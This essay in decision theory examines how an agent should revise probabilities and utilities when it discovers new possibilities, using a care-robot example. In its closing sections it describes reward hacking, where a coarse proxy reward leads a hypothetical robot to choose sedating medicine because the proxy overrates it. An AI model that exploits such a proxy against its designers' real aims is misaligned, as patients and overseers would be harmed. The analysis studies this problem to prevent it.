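The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that finding one's possibilities too coarse is no reason to change one's attitude to them. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, challenges the general version of reverse Bayesianism that Bradley endorses. In her example, you are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so you also assign probability 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". It then occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

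If all the old ratios stay the same, "Bob" and "tenant" must remain equally probable, so the other tenant gets a probability of 0. Restricting the rule to mutually exclusive propositions doesn't help, because the ratio of "landlord" to "tenant" fixes both at 0.5, and the ratio of "landlord" to "Bob" then fixes "Bob" at 0.5 too. You also can't start the other tenant at 0 and raise the probability later, because conditioning never raises a probability from 0.

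The natural response is to keep the landlord and Bob equal and let the probability of "tenant" rise. But Mahtani's second example calls for a different response. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Suppose you give the new possibility 0.2 in each case.

| Situation | Landlord or heads | Bob or lion | Other tenant or Stonehenge | Tenant or tails in total |
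|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either case, before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered | 0.5 |
| Flat, after | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Coin, after | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The two cases start with the same logical relations and the same probabilities, so a rule that uses only these can't give different answers for them. Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes to possibilities that have not consciously occurred to them. If the singer shouted that he and Bob were both tenants, you would be mildly surprised on a first visit to what looked like communal housing, but astonished if you had known the household for years. On her account, awareness growth often comes with ordinary evidence. An unfamiliar tone in the singing makes it more likely that the singer is a tenant, but glimpsing a Stonehenge coin doesn't make tails more likely. She accepts that this does not explain cases where a possibility just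 occurs to someone and their probabilities change.

Her account may not help with the care robot, since a robot with no representation of sedation may have no hidden attitude to it. But the examples also differ in where the old probabilities came from. You gave tails 0.5 because the coin is fair, whatever picture it shows, whereas you gave "tenant" 0.5 because you thought two people lived in the flat, which you have just begun to doubt.

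### When the new distinction is relevant

Steele and Stefánsson argue that even a pure refinement can change the ratios between the old probabilities. In their cinema example, you realise that the dialogue in tonight's film might be easy or hard. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy dialogue, which you associate with thrillers. To put numbers on this, suppose "thriller" and "comedy" each had probability 0.5, and you now give easy dialogue 0.8. If thrillers make up 70% of films with easy dialogue and 20% of those with hard dialogue, the probability of a thriller rises to (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.6.

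A defender of the rule might reply that you already knew about the owner and should have expected a thriller all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you lacked a step in the inference, because you had not thought of language as a way for a film to be difficult. Another defence splits the change into a refinement that leaves the probabilities unchanged and later learning that shifts them. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc, because nothing prompts the later step. The split could still be useful for an artificial agent, which could refine its model with the old probabilities in place and then search its stored evidence for anything that the new distinction makes relevant.

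Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the old ratio should stay the same when the new awareness is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison. Mahtani quotes a formal definition from an earlier draft of theirs. Let D be the proposition that at least one of the new propositions is true. The change is irrelevant to A versus B if D rules out both A and B, or if

P′(A | D) / P′(B | D) = P(A) / P(B)

This gives the natural answer for the flat. "Another tenant is singing" rules out both the landlord and Bob, so their probabilities stay equal, while the probability of "tenant" can rise. But Mahtani shows that it fails for the coin. Stonehenge rules out both heads and the lion, so their probabilities must also stay equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads falls to 0.4, so adding a possible picture makes a fair coin favour tails.

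The definition also helps little with refinement. In the cinema example, the dialogue must be either easy or hard, so D is certain and the condition only restates that the ratio hasn't changed. For the care robot, D is "content or sedated", which is equivalent to "calm" and so rules out "distressed". The discovery can therefore never count as irrelevant to comparing the two. The informal idea of relevance still seems right, but we need another way to apply it.

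### Matching old propositions to new ones

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) replies to Mahtani by separating two stages. The agent first revises its awareness, which includes deciding which new propositions correspond to which old ones. It then extends its beliefs to the new propositions, and a reformulated reverse Bayesianism applies at this second stage.

In the flat, for example, you could match the old "tenant" with the new "Bob", since Bob was the only tenant you had in mind. The other tenant is then an addition, and the probabilities of the landlord and Bob shrink equally. For the coin, you could match the old "tails" with the new "tails", which makes the discovery a refinement. Roussos recommends matching propositions conservatively, to preserve the agent's earlier reasoning about how they relate, and works this out for a special case. The approach can give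 sensible answers in both examples, but the answers depend mostly on how you match the propositions. To match them this way, you have to recognise that the old 0.5 belonged to Bob in one case and to tails in the other.

De Canson would avoid the matching problem by treating all awareness growth as refinement. If your original list included "someone else", you might have given the landlord and Bob 0.4 each and left 0.2 for anyone else. If you then think of another tenant, you split "someone else" and keep every old probability the same. De Canson points out that we often know something about the probability of such a catch-all. For example, a person whose friend loves experimental literature has reason to expect a wrapped book to be neither a novel nor a collection of poems.

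On this view, every old proposition remains, so reverse Bayesianism is easier to state. But it doesn't follow that the old probabilities should stay the same. The cinema example is already a refinement, and easy dialogue would still make a thriller more likely than a comedy if "some other genre" were added to the list.

### Whether the old probabilities still have authority

Pettigrew examines whether the standard arguments for conditioning also apply when awareness grows. He considers six, which form three pairs, each with one version about practical gains and one about accuracy. They support different conclusions:

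- **Choosing the best plan.** An agent should adopt the updating plan that its present probabilities expect to do best. But it can't assign a probability to a specific discovery without already making that discovery, so it can't calculate the expectation. This places no constraint on the new probabilities.
- **Avoiding sure loss.** An agent's present probabilities should be a weighted average of those it might adopt later. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. You could plan to lower the probability of whichever side you later split from 1/2 to 5/12. This is odd, but the two plans balance out, so the requirement permits it.
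- **Judging the new probabilities by the old ones.** On standard measures of accuracy, every distribution expects itself to be more accurate than any other. The old probabilities therefore recommend keeping themselves after a refinement. After an expansion they give no recommendation, because the old states no longer cover every possibility.

Only the last pair supports a conservative lift, and only if the old probabilities are still the right standard. Pettigrew thinks awareness growth can give you reason to doubt that they are. Suppose you divided your belief equally among Jan's three possible views because you knew nothing about how common they were. You then learn that liberals may be ordoliberals or classical liberals. You might reasonably give all four views 1/4, since you would have done so if you had known about them from the start. The probability that Jan is a liberal then rises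 from 1/3 to 1/2. Maximising entropy afresh gives the same result. Pettigrew notes that awareness growth poses no separate problem for people who, like Jaynes, believe the evidence determines a unique rational distribution, because they can recalculate it without using the old one.

An obvious objection is that the two kinds of liberal belong at a lower level of classification than centrists and conservatives. Pettigrew replies that political categories depend partly on political strategy, and that a view's level doesn't indicate how many people hold it. Even so, giving the four views equal shares needs its own justification, as it did for the original three.

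Another objection to changing a probability without new evidence concerns accuracy. In the herbal tea example, maximising afresh raised the probability of "calm" from 1/2 to 2/3. If we measure inaccuracy by squared error and add the errors from before and after the change, the total is 0.361 if the patient is calm and 0.694 if not. A robot that had assigned 7/12 both times would have scored 0.347 or 0.681, which is lower in both cases. Pettigrew accepts this result but denies that the change is irrational, because by the time the robot refines its model, it can no longer choose what it believed earlier, and keeping 1/2 is not certain to be more accurate than moving to 2/3.

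Schipper shows that even slight doubt about the old probabilities can change their ratios. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a distribution that gives "calm" 1/2 and 10% confident in one that gives it 2/3, and it acts on the distribution it trusts most. After a refinement, it considers ten ways to divide the first distribution's probabilities among the refined states, and only one way to divide the second's. Each of the ten gets 9% of its confidence, while the one version of the second gets 10%. The agent therefore switches from 1/2 to 2/3, although its total confidence in each original distribution hasn't changed.

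Schipper suggests that this kind of revision may suit transformative experiences, which give people reason to reconsider their old beliefs. But the switch in the example happens because the agent uses only the most probable distribution. An agent that averaged the distributions would give "calm" a probability of about 0.517 both before and after the refinement. Its answer would not depend on how many ways of splitting each distribution it considered.

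### Experiments with urns

Becker and colleagues tested whether people follow reverse Bayesianism. In their first experiment, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. They estimated the probability of each prize, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. The experimenters then produced a second urn with a new prize, worth either 15 or 375 tokens, and emptied it into the first. Some participants had heard beforehand that new prizes might appear. Everyone then estimated the probabilities again.

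On average, participants lowered each old prize's probability by between 8 and 14 percentage points, but the ratio of the two probabilities hardly changed. Only one of the four groups showed a statistically significant shift in the ratio, and it was small. Only about a fifth of individuals kept their ratio constant, and most of the others changed it slightly, some raising it and others lowering it.

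In the second experiment, 174 participants at the University of Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, without knowing which colours the urns contained. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles there were of each colour they had seen, and how many there were of colours they had not seen. The researchers made nine comparisons of the ratios before and after a new colour appeared, and found no significant change after correcting for the number of tests. Part of this stability may come from a button that let participants re-enter their previous estimates. In each comparison, between a fifth and two fifths of participants left the old estimates unchanged.

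Schipper reports that he and Ma tested the axiom about attitudes to risk in an earlier experiment and could not reject it. That experiment added outcomes to lotteries, so it did not involve discoveries that might change a person's outlook. *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, the published version of the urn study, also reports a limit, because participants eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one when the whole regime could change.

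The urn experiments give good evidence that people can preserve a ratio when there is a clear reason to do so. The old balls were still in the urn, so their relative numbers had not changed. But both experiments tested expansion. To test refinement, researchers could tell participants that the 80-token balls come in two colours and ask again how likely an 80-token prize is. A case like Jan's politics would be more revealing, because the original probabilities are not based on a count of balls.

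### Testing whether a split is evidence

Pettigrew thinks people tend to abandon their old probabilities when they realise that the same evidence would have led them to different ones had they known of the new possibility from the start. He offers this as a description of what people do, but it also suggests a test for whether to keep a cell's old probability after splitting it. If someone who had all your evidence and had always known about the split would give the cell the same total as you did, you can keep that total and divide it. If not, the discovery bears on the cell itself, and you need to work out the total again.

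The robot should keep 0.9 for the medicine if the figure comes from adequate records of how many patients became calm. Those records already counted sedated patients as calm, so someone who knew about sedation would get the same figure. But the 1/2 for the herbal tea came only from the number of states on the list. Someone with a longer list might choose 2/3, or might reject giving the states equal probabilities.

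The total can also change when the robot originally reasoned from causes. Suppose it gave a new tablet a 0.5 chance of calming a patient because the tablet relieves pain half the time. It also had a note that the tablet makes 40% of the other patients drowsy, but it didn't connect drowsiness with being calm. Once it recognises that drowsy patients count as calm, the probability of "calm" should rise to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. A conservative lift would keep the total at 0.5 and divide that among the refined states instead of 0.7.

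How you discover a split may be evidence too. It is evidence about the cell's total if the person who had always known about the split would change that total on receiving the same news. If the robot reads in a general textbook that calm patients may be sedated, the total should usually stay the same. If it learns about sedation from a nurse's report that unusually many patients are asleep today, "calm" has become more likely, and the robot should condition on the report. To apply either part of the test, the robot needs a record of how it arrived at each probability.

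## Whether a coarse utility is a final verdict or an average

How the designer arrived at each utility also matters. The designer gave "calm" a utility of 1 before anyone had separated content patients from sedated ones, so the 1 could be a verdict on calmness itself or an average over the calm patients the designer expected. If it is a verdict, every calm patient has a utility of 1, including the sedated ones, as under an exact version of de Blanc's map or Armstrong's refactoring. If it is an average, the refined utilities can take any values that average to 1 over the patients the designer expected.

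### Jeffrey's averages

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, every utility is an average. Jeffrey treated actions, states and outcomes alike as propositions, each with a probability and a desirability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives his equation for the desirability of a proposition p:

Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the ways p could be true, exactly one of which holds if p does. We could divide "it is raining" by whether we go to the beach or by how many millimetres fall per hour, and both divisions must give it the same desirability. Each part is an uncertain prospect rather than a final outcome, and the theory assumes that we can always divide it further.

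Averaging, one of the axioms behind the equation, requires the desirability of "p or q" to lie between those of p and q when p and q can't both be true. So "content" and "sedated" can't both be worth more than "calm", or both worth less. Where "calm" falls between them depends on how common each is among calm patients. Suppose contentment is worth 1 and sedation 0.2. If 80% of calm patients are content and the rest are sedated, "calm" is worth 0.84. If only half are content, it is worth 0.6. The designer's value of 1 was right only if all calm patients were content.

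The mix can also depend on what the robot does. Jeffrey's equation allows for this, because it evaluates each action with probabilities conditional on that action. If talking produces only contentment and the medicine only sedation, "calm" is worth 1 after a conversation and 0.2 after a dose. Talking is then worth 0.6 and the medicine 0.18. But a utility function on the coarse states can assign only one value to "calm". If that value is 0.84, the robot scores the medicine at about 0.76 and talking at about 0.5, so it wrongly chooses the medicine.

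The coarse model values an action a correctly if, for every coarse state c that a might produce,

U(c) = Σ P′(x | c, a) × U′(x), summed over the refined states x in the cell of c

This holds for every action if all the members of a cell have the same utility, as they do on the verdict reading. It also holds on the average reading, where U(c) is the average utility for the mix of members in cell c, but only as long as the robot's actions don't change that mix.

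### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory separates outcomes from states and gives utilities only to outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this works only if the description of each outcome includes everything that matters to its value. Suppose you prefer lemonade to cocoa on hot days and cocoa on cold ones. One of Savage's axioms requires your ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state, so "I drink lemonade" is too coarse. You need to split it into drinking lemonade in hot weather and in cold weather, and perhaps again by whether you share it with a friend who loves lemonade. Once the description includes everything relevant, the outcome's utility is a final verdict.

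Nobody can describe outcomes in complete detail. Savage accepted that people make real decisions in "small worlds", which leave out most of what a complete "grand world" would contain. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage thought it would be "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, though modern Bayesians often do. Knowing the outcome in a small world still leaves uncertainty about the outcome in the grand world. We therefore need to know when the probabilities and utilities derived from the small world agree with those of the grand world.

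The probabilities inferred from a small world can differ from your actual ones even if your preferences satisfy the axiom. Suppose hot and cold days are equally likely, and a glass of lemonade is worth 2 on a hot day and 1 on a cold day. Half a glass is worth half as much, and no lemonade is worth 0. You prefer more lemonade to less in both kinds of weather, as the axiom requires. In advance, a glass served only if the day is hot is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and a glass served only if it is cold is worth 0.5. In a small world where a glass has a single utility, this difference can come only from the probabilities, so anyone who inferred your beliefs from your choices would conclude that you give a hot day a probability of 2/3.

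That small world still ranks every lemonade option correctly, because the wrong probability exactly offsets the missing distinction. It fails when a new kind of prize is added. If a cash prize is worth the same in any weather, betting on cold to win it is as good as betting on hot, but the small world's probabilities make hot the better bet. Savage called a small world that satisfies his axioms a "pseudo-microcosm", and reserved "microcosm" for one whose probabilities also agree with the grand world's. The probabilities agree if each outcome has the same average value in every small-world state, which is close to the condition for the care robot. But checking this requires the distinctions that the small world leaves out. Savage found his own treatment unsatisfactory because it seemed "incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously".

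Correlations with things outside the small world cause a further problem. Two bets with the same prizes and odds look identical in a small world that contains only the bets, but if one pays when your business fails and the other when it thrives, you may have good reason to prefer the first. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) shows that Savage's axioms make it optimal to maximise expected utility within a small world only if its lotteries are independent of those in other small worlds. Without independence, the axioms lead to a more complicated rule. Economists had already proposed special cases of this rule to explain how people depart from expected utility.

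### Utilities that are neither

A coarse utility may also be a rounded value, such as the utility of the worst outcome it covers, rather than a final verdict or an average. In *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, Dietrich (2018) extends Savage's theory to agents whose outcomes become finer or coarser. His "classical" agent uses averages, so it gives "rich" the expected utility of being very rich or moderately rich, given that one is rich. He also describes an agent that rounds. It groups objective outcomes from 0 to 100 into intervals and might give each interval the utility of its lowest number. If utility equals the number itself, the interval from 50 to 100 is worth 50. Splitting it at 75 gives two intervals worth 50 and 75, whose average is above 50 unless the upper one has probability 0. The designer's 1 for "calm" might likewise be a minimum that any acceptable kind of calm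 would reach.

Dietrich's axioms don't settle which reading is right. They require the new utilities of outcomes that stay on the list to equal the old ones multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. They place no such restriction on an outcome that splits. The agent may even value a merged outcome more highly than either of its parts, which Dietrich calls a "dynamic dominance violation". Averaging rules this out, but Dietrich doubts that the classical agent, which averages, is realistic. It is hard to see how an agent could average over finer outcomes it can't conceive of.

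This is a good objection to treating the 1 as an average if the designer had never encountered sedation. It is weaker if the designer scored "calm" from memories of real patients, since some of them may have been sedated even if the designer had no separate category for them. Shafer (1986) goes further in *Savage Revisited*, saying that people construct their small worlds and the probabilities and preferences they use in them. On his view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares a decision to a gambler's decision in a game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. If he is right, the designer may have had no view about sedation for the 1 to summarise, and would have to form one now.

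Economists who study growing awareness mostly avoid the question. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster's complaint that, under traditional theory, a complete map of someone's preferences among existing goods lets us infer nothing about their preferences once a new good appears. Reverse Bayesianism partly addresses this complaint because it keeps the old ranking of lotteries. But when a new act splits the states, it doesn't split the consequences, so nobody has to assign utilities to the parts of a consequence such as "calm".

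### Colthurst's staircase

Thomas Colthurst raised the question for artificial agents in a 2013 response to de Blanc. He imagines a robot on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, whose utility is the number of its position. It then discovers there are really a hundred positions, 0 to 99, ten for each old one. The pulled-back utility of position x is x/10 rounded down, so the robot gains nothing by moving from 10 to 19 but a full unit by moving from 19 to 20. Once it reaches 90, it has no reason to go on to 99, though it was meant to seek the far end. Colthurst compares this to aliasing in signal processing, where coarse sampling puts false jagged edges into a smooth signal.

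He suggests that the robot wants something more like x/10 without the rounding. He proposes a general rule, "Bayesian anti-aliasing", under which the designer gives the robot a prior probability distribution over utility functions. After a refinement, the robot adopts the most probable function whose average over each cell equals the old utility. x/10 doesn't quite satisfy this rule, because it averages 1.45 instead of 1 over positions 10 to 19, and its average in every other cell is also 0.45 too high. The error is harmless, since subtracting 0.45 everywhere corrects the averages without changing how the robot ranks actions.

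The result depends on the prior, which Colthurst says should express the robot's "meta-preferences", its preferences about what its utility function should be like. He gives three examples:

- **Smoothness.** Nearby states should have similar utilities, where two states are nearby if the robot's actions easily turn one into the other.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping some states makes no difference to how the robot's actions work, it should make no difference to their utilities.
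- **Simplicity.** A short, fast computer program should be able to compute the utility function.

These work well on a line, where the order of the positions shows which way value should increase. They help less with the patient, because a single dose turns a content patient into a sedated one. Smoothness would therefore bring the utilities of those two states closer together, and on its own it would set both to 1, which is the pulled-back utility. But one overdose can turn a living patient into a dead one, so how easily an action changes one state into another is a poor guide to how much the change matters. Colthurst thinks the designer has to give the robot good meta-preferences as well as a good utility function, and he doesn't expect mathematics to supply the whole prior.

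One reader replied that de Blanc's map is probabilistic, so position 19 could count as partly old position 1 and partly old position 2, which would smooth out the step. This is a fair point about de Blanc's method, but it doesn't apply to an exact refinement, where each new state belongs to one old state. Smoothing also produces only mixtures of old utilities, so no new state can be worth more than the best old one. If "calm" was the best old state and its average must stay at 1, content and sedated patients must both be worth exactly 1.

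### What an average leaves open

Colthurst's constraint gives every member of a cell equal weight, so it has the same dependence on how finely we divide states as the equal split of probability. Jeffrey's equation suggests weighting them by how common they were. Suppose that 80% of the calm patients behind the designer's 1 were content and 20% were sedated. If c is the utility of contentment and s that of sedation, then

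0.8c + 0.2s = 1

Suppose also that utilities can range from 0 to 1.25. The upper limit must be above 1 for the average reading to make any difference, because numbers no greater than 1 can average 1 only if they all equal 1. With this range, contentment must be worth between 0.9375 and 1.25, but sedation can be worth anything from 0 to 1.25. If talking again produces only contentment and the medicine produces only sedation, the robot's choice depends on which pair of values is right.

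| Sedation | Contentment | Value of the medicine (0.9s) | Value of talking (0.6c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1.25 | 0.9375 | 1.125 | 0.5625 |

Every row is equally consistent with the designer's utility of 1. The medicine is better if sedation is worth more than about 0.71, and the old utility provides no evidence about whether it is.

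The average depends less on rarer sub-states. If half of the calm patients had been sedated, sedation would have to be worth at least 0.75. If only 1% had been, the utility of contentment would have to be between about 0.997 and 1.010, while sedation could still be worth anything from 0 to 1.25. If utilities had no lower limit, a reaction worth −100 that affected one calm patient in 10,000 would reduce the average by only about 0.01.

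This matters because rare sub-states may not stay rare. The past mix reflects what people did on the ward before the robot arrived, and a robot that maximises expected utility may produce a very different one. Suppose the robot's prior wrongly values sedation at 1.25. The average doesn't reveal the mistake, and the robot will choose the medicine because of it. If the robot has guessed the values of many rare sub-states, the one it pursues is likely to be one it has overrated. So if the designer's old number is an average, it is least informative about the states where a mistake could do the most harm.

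### Expecting to refine one's values

So far the robot has had to work out its utilities after discovering a distinction. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) ask whether an agent should look for such distinctions before it acts. In their main example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and are about to fight over it when they stop to think about what "divide the orange" could mean. They realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

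They work in Jeffrey's framework, and what the agent refines is an action. A binary refinement splits an action A into two more specific ones, A₁ and A₂, either of which the agent can then choose. Beforehand, the agent doesn't know what the distinction will be. It has only a probability distribution over how the refinement might turn out, covering the utilities u₁ and u₂ it will give to the new actions and the share q of A's probability that will go to A₁. The refinement reflection principle requires its present utility for A to match its expectation:

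U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

In other words, the agent doesn't expect A to turn out better or worse on average than it now thinks. This is weaker than Colthurst's constraint, which requires the new utilities to average exactly to the old one. London and Mohseni allow the average to change as long as the agent couldn't predict the direction. They treat A's probability the same way. It can change when the agent refines A, so their account doesn't require a conservative lift, but the expected change has to be zero.

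Their main theorem is that refining has a strictly positive expected value under these conditions:

- A is currently the agent's best action.
- The agent's expectations satisfy the reflection principle.
- There is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.
- Both new actions will have positive probability, so q is strictly between 0 and 1.
- Refining costs nothing.

The larger of two numbers is at least as great as any weighted average of them, and strictly greater if they differ and both weights are positive. After refining, the agent can choose the better of A₁ and A₂, so its expected utility is at least the expected value of the larger of u₁ and u₂. This exceeds the expected value of the average, which by the reflection principle is U₀(A), the value of the agent's best action before refining.

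For example, suppose the robot values the medicine at 0.9 and is about to distinguish a small dose from a large one. It expects one dose to be worth 0.95 and the other 0.85, but has no idea which, and assigns each dose half of the medicine's probability. The average will be 0.9 either way, but the robot can then choose the better dose, so it expects to gain 0.05. London and Mohseni show that if each refinement reduces utility by a fixed amount, and the expected gains from successive refinements shrink towards zero, the agent should continue until the next expected gain is smaller than that amount.

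The gain comes from having a new choice, and many refinements of a world model don't provide one. When the robot splits "calm" into content and sedated, it can't directly choose for its patient to be content. It could still find that talking is better than the medicine once it learns what sedation is worth, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a strict gain from that.

How much the theorem matters also depends on how far the agent trusts its later valuations, because the gain is measured by the utilities the agent will have after refining. Suppose the true value of both doses is 0.9, and the robot's reflection only adds a random error that raises its valuation of one dose by 0.05 and lowers the other by 0.05. All the theorem's conditions still hold, and the robot expects to gain 0.05, but it gains nothing by the true values.

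To exclude this case, the agent would need to defer to each particular later valuation. If it learned that it was going to value the small dose at 0.95, it would have to value that dose at 0.95 now. Philosophers usually state reflection principles for belief in this stronger form, but the refinement reflection principle constrains only the overall expectation. London and Mohseni consider an agent that is specifying more precisely what it already cares about, and they set aside experiences that transform its preferences. Such an agent can reasonably defer to its later valuations. But the robot will expect to gain from refining its values whether it is specifying them or transforming them, so a designer would need some independent reason to think that it is specifying them.

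## How each method fails to preserve values

Suppose the designer reviews the robot's values and directly assigns a utility of 1 to contentment, as "calm" had, and 0.2 to sedation. Both fit the old utility of 1, even if it was an average, provided every calm patient the designer had in mind was content. The robot still doesn't know which of its actions sedate people. As in the example for Jeffrey's equation, talking in fact produces only contentment and the medicine only sedation. Talking is therefore worth 0.6, the medicine 0.18 and calling the nurse 0.5, so the robot should talk.

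The table gives what each method computes without knowing what the actions do to calm patients.

| Method | Talk | Medicine | Nurse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.5 | Talk |
| Pulled-back utility | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Medicine |
| Least commitment | 0.12 to 0.6 | 0.18 to 0.9 | 0.5 | None |
| Maximum entropy | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.5 | Medicine |
| Maximum entropy, after "sedated" splits in two | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.5 | Nurse |
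| Maximin | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.5 | Nurse |
| Largest regret, if the mix of calm patients may differ by action | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | Nurse |
| Largest regret, if the mix is the same after every action | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 | Medicine |

The last two rows show how far an action's expected utility could fall short of the best action's under any distribution the robot considers possible, so lower is better.

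None of the methods selects talking. A robot that gives the medicine loses 0.42 compared with talking, and one that calls the nurse loses 0.1.

The two regret rows differ only in what the robot assumes about its own ignorance. The same choice comes up in robust planning, which looks for plans that work even when the model is uncertain. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), researchers commonly treat the uncertainty about each action as independent because the general problem is computationally intractable, though in practice the uncertainties are often correlated. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with two actions and one unknown number p. The first action leads to a good state with probability p, and the second with probability 1 − p. If we judge the actions separately, either might never reach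 the good state. But choosing between them with a fair coin toss reaches it with probability 1/2, whatever p is.

So knowing how actions are linked can help a lot, but assuming a false link can lead to larger losses than expected. The robot that assumes the same mix after every action gives the medicine expecting to lose at most 0.32, but it loses 0.42.

### One number for each cell

The pulled-back utility, maximum entropy and maximin have little in common as philosophies, but here they all replace the calm cell with a single number. The pulled-back utility uses the old value, 1. Maximum entropy uses the mean, 0.6, and maximin uses the minimum, 0.2. Let v be the number for "calm" and d the number for "distressed". Then

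value of the medicine − value of talking = (0.9v + 0.1d) − (0.6v + 0.4d) = 0.3(v − d)

The medicine therefore ranks above talking whenever v is greater than d. A method could reverse this ranking only by valuing calm patients below distressed ones, but even a sedated patient (0.2) is better off than a distressed one (0). No single value of v can fix this, because "calm" is worth 1 after a conversation and 0.2 after a dose.

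Assuming a common mix causes the same problem in the credal set. Every distribution with a common mix gives "calm" a single average between 0.2 and 1, whichever action is taken, so the medicine beats talking under all of them. The least-commitment intervals include the truth only because they let the mix vary by action.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a small example of the same loss over a sequence of moves. The example merges two states that lead to different places. What happens next depends on how the agent reached the merged state, which the merged state doesn't record. We can build a coarse model by averaging over the merged states, but the merger doesn't determine the weights in that average, so many coarse models correspond to one detailed model.

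Even the best single number for a group can be far from some of the values it covers. Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, note that its error is half the difference between the group's highest and lowest values. For "calm", the best number is 0.6 and its error is 0.4. Maximum entropy also uses 0.6 here, and it still favours the medicine.

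Guan and his co-authors identify a separate loss, which arises because an agent must treat all the states in a group alike. For example, a robot that can't tell sedated patients from content ones can't check the breathing of only the sedated ones. This loss depends on the actions available, so estimates of how good each state is can't reveal it. Their algorithm therefore keeps an estimate for each action in each group. A similar change would let the care robot store separate values for "calm after talking" and "calm after the medicine", though it would still have to find out what those values are.

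Using one number is harmless when the members of a cell are alike in the ways that matter. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) calls a merger exact if the merged states have the same rewards and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities, and bounds the value an agent can lose otherwise. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) proves a related guarantee for something very close to the pulled-back utility. The designer works out a reward for each action in each coarse state, then gives every refined state the reward of its coarse state. An agent that follows these rewards optimally loses at most

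2ε_R / (1 − γ)² + γ ε_T R_max / (2(1 − γ)³)

ε_R and ε_T measure how much the states in a group differ in their rewards and in where actions lead from them. R_max is the largest reward, and γ is a number below 1 that sets the weight of future rewards. If every group is uniform, ε_R and ε_T are both zero. But contentment and sedation differ in reward by 0.8, so even with γ = 0 the bound is 1.6. The robot's utilities only run from 0 to 1, so this bound guarantees nothing about them.

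A coarse reward can rank outcomes wrongly when it ignores differences in their value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 3. The robot's instructions award 1 point for each room. This reward ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two together are worth 2.5. If the kitchen were worth 2, the ranking would be correct.

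"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy's value while lowering the true value. Its main theorem shows that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, an unhackable proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does unless it rates them all equally. A coarse reward that ignores a difference in value will usually fail this test. In one of the paper's examples, which resembles Colthurst's staircase, the true reward is smooth and the proxy is step-shaped. The agent can stay where it is or gamble between two other positions, and the two rewards rank these options in opposite orders.

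The test is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, and a hackable proxy need not lead to bad behaviour. A coarse reward can pass the test if the set of options is limited. For example, if the care robot could only talk or call the nurse, the pulled-back utility would rank its options correctly, because neither involves sedating anyone.

### Choosing the highest value

An agent doesn't pick its actions at random from those it has scored. It picks the one with the highest score, which makes errors within cells more damaging. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a bound on the resulting loss, which simplifies to

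loss ≤ (true value of the best action − highest estimated value) + largest overestimate of any action

For the care robot, the bound equals the actual loss under all three methods.

| Method | Best true value minus highest estimate | Largest overestimate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulled-back utility | 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 | 0.72 (medicine) | 0.42 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.6 − 0.54 = 0.06 | 0.36 (medicine) | 0.42 |
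| Maximin | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Maximin never overestimates an action, so its whole loss comes from underestimating the value of talking. The other two methods overestimate the medicine because it sedates patients, which is also why it calms more of them and scores well.

Suppose the robot can choose the size of the dose, z, from 0 (just talking) to 1 (the full dose). Suppose also that the probability of "calm" is 0.6 + 0.3z and the share of calm patients who are sedated is z.

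| z | Pulled-back value | True value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

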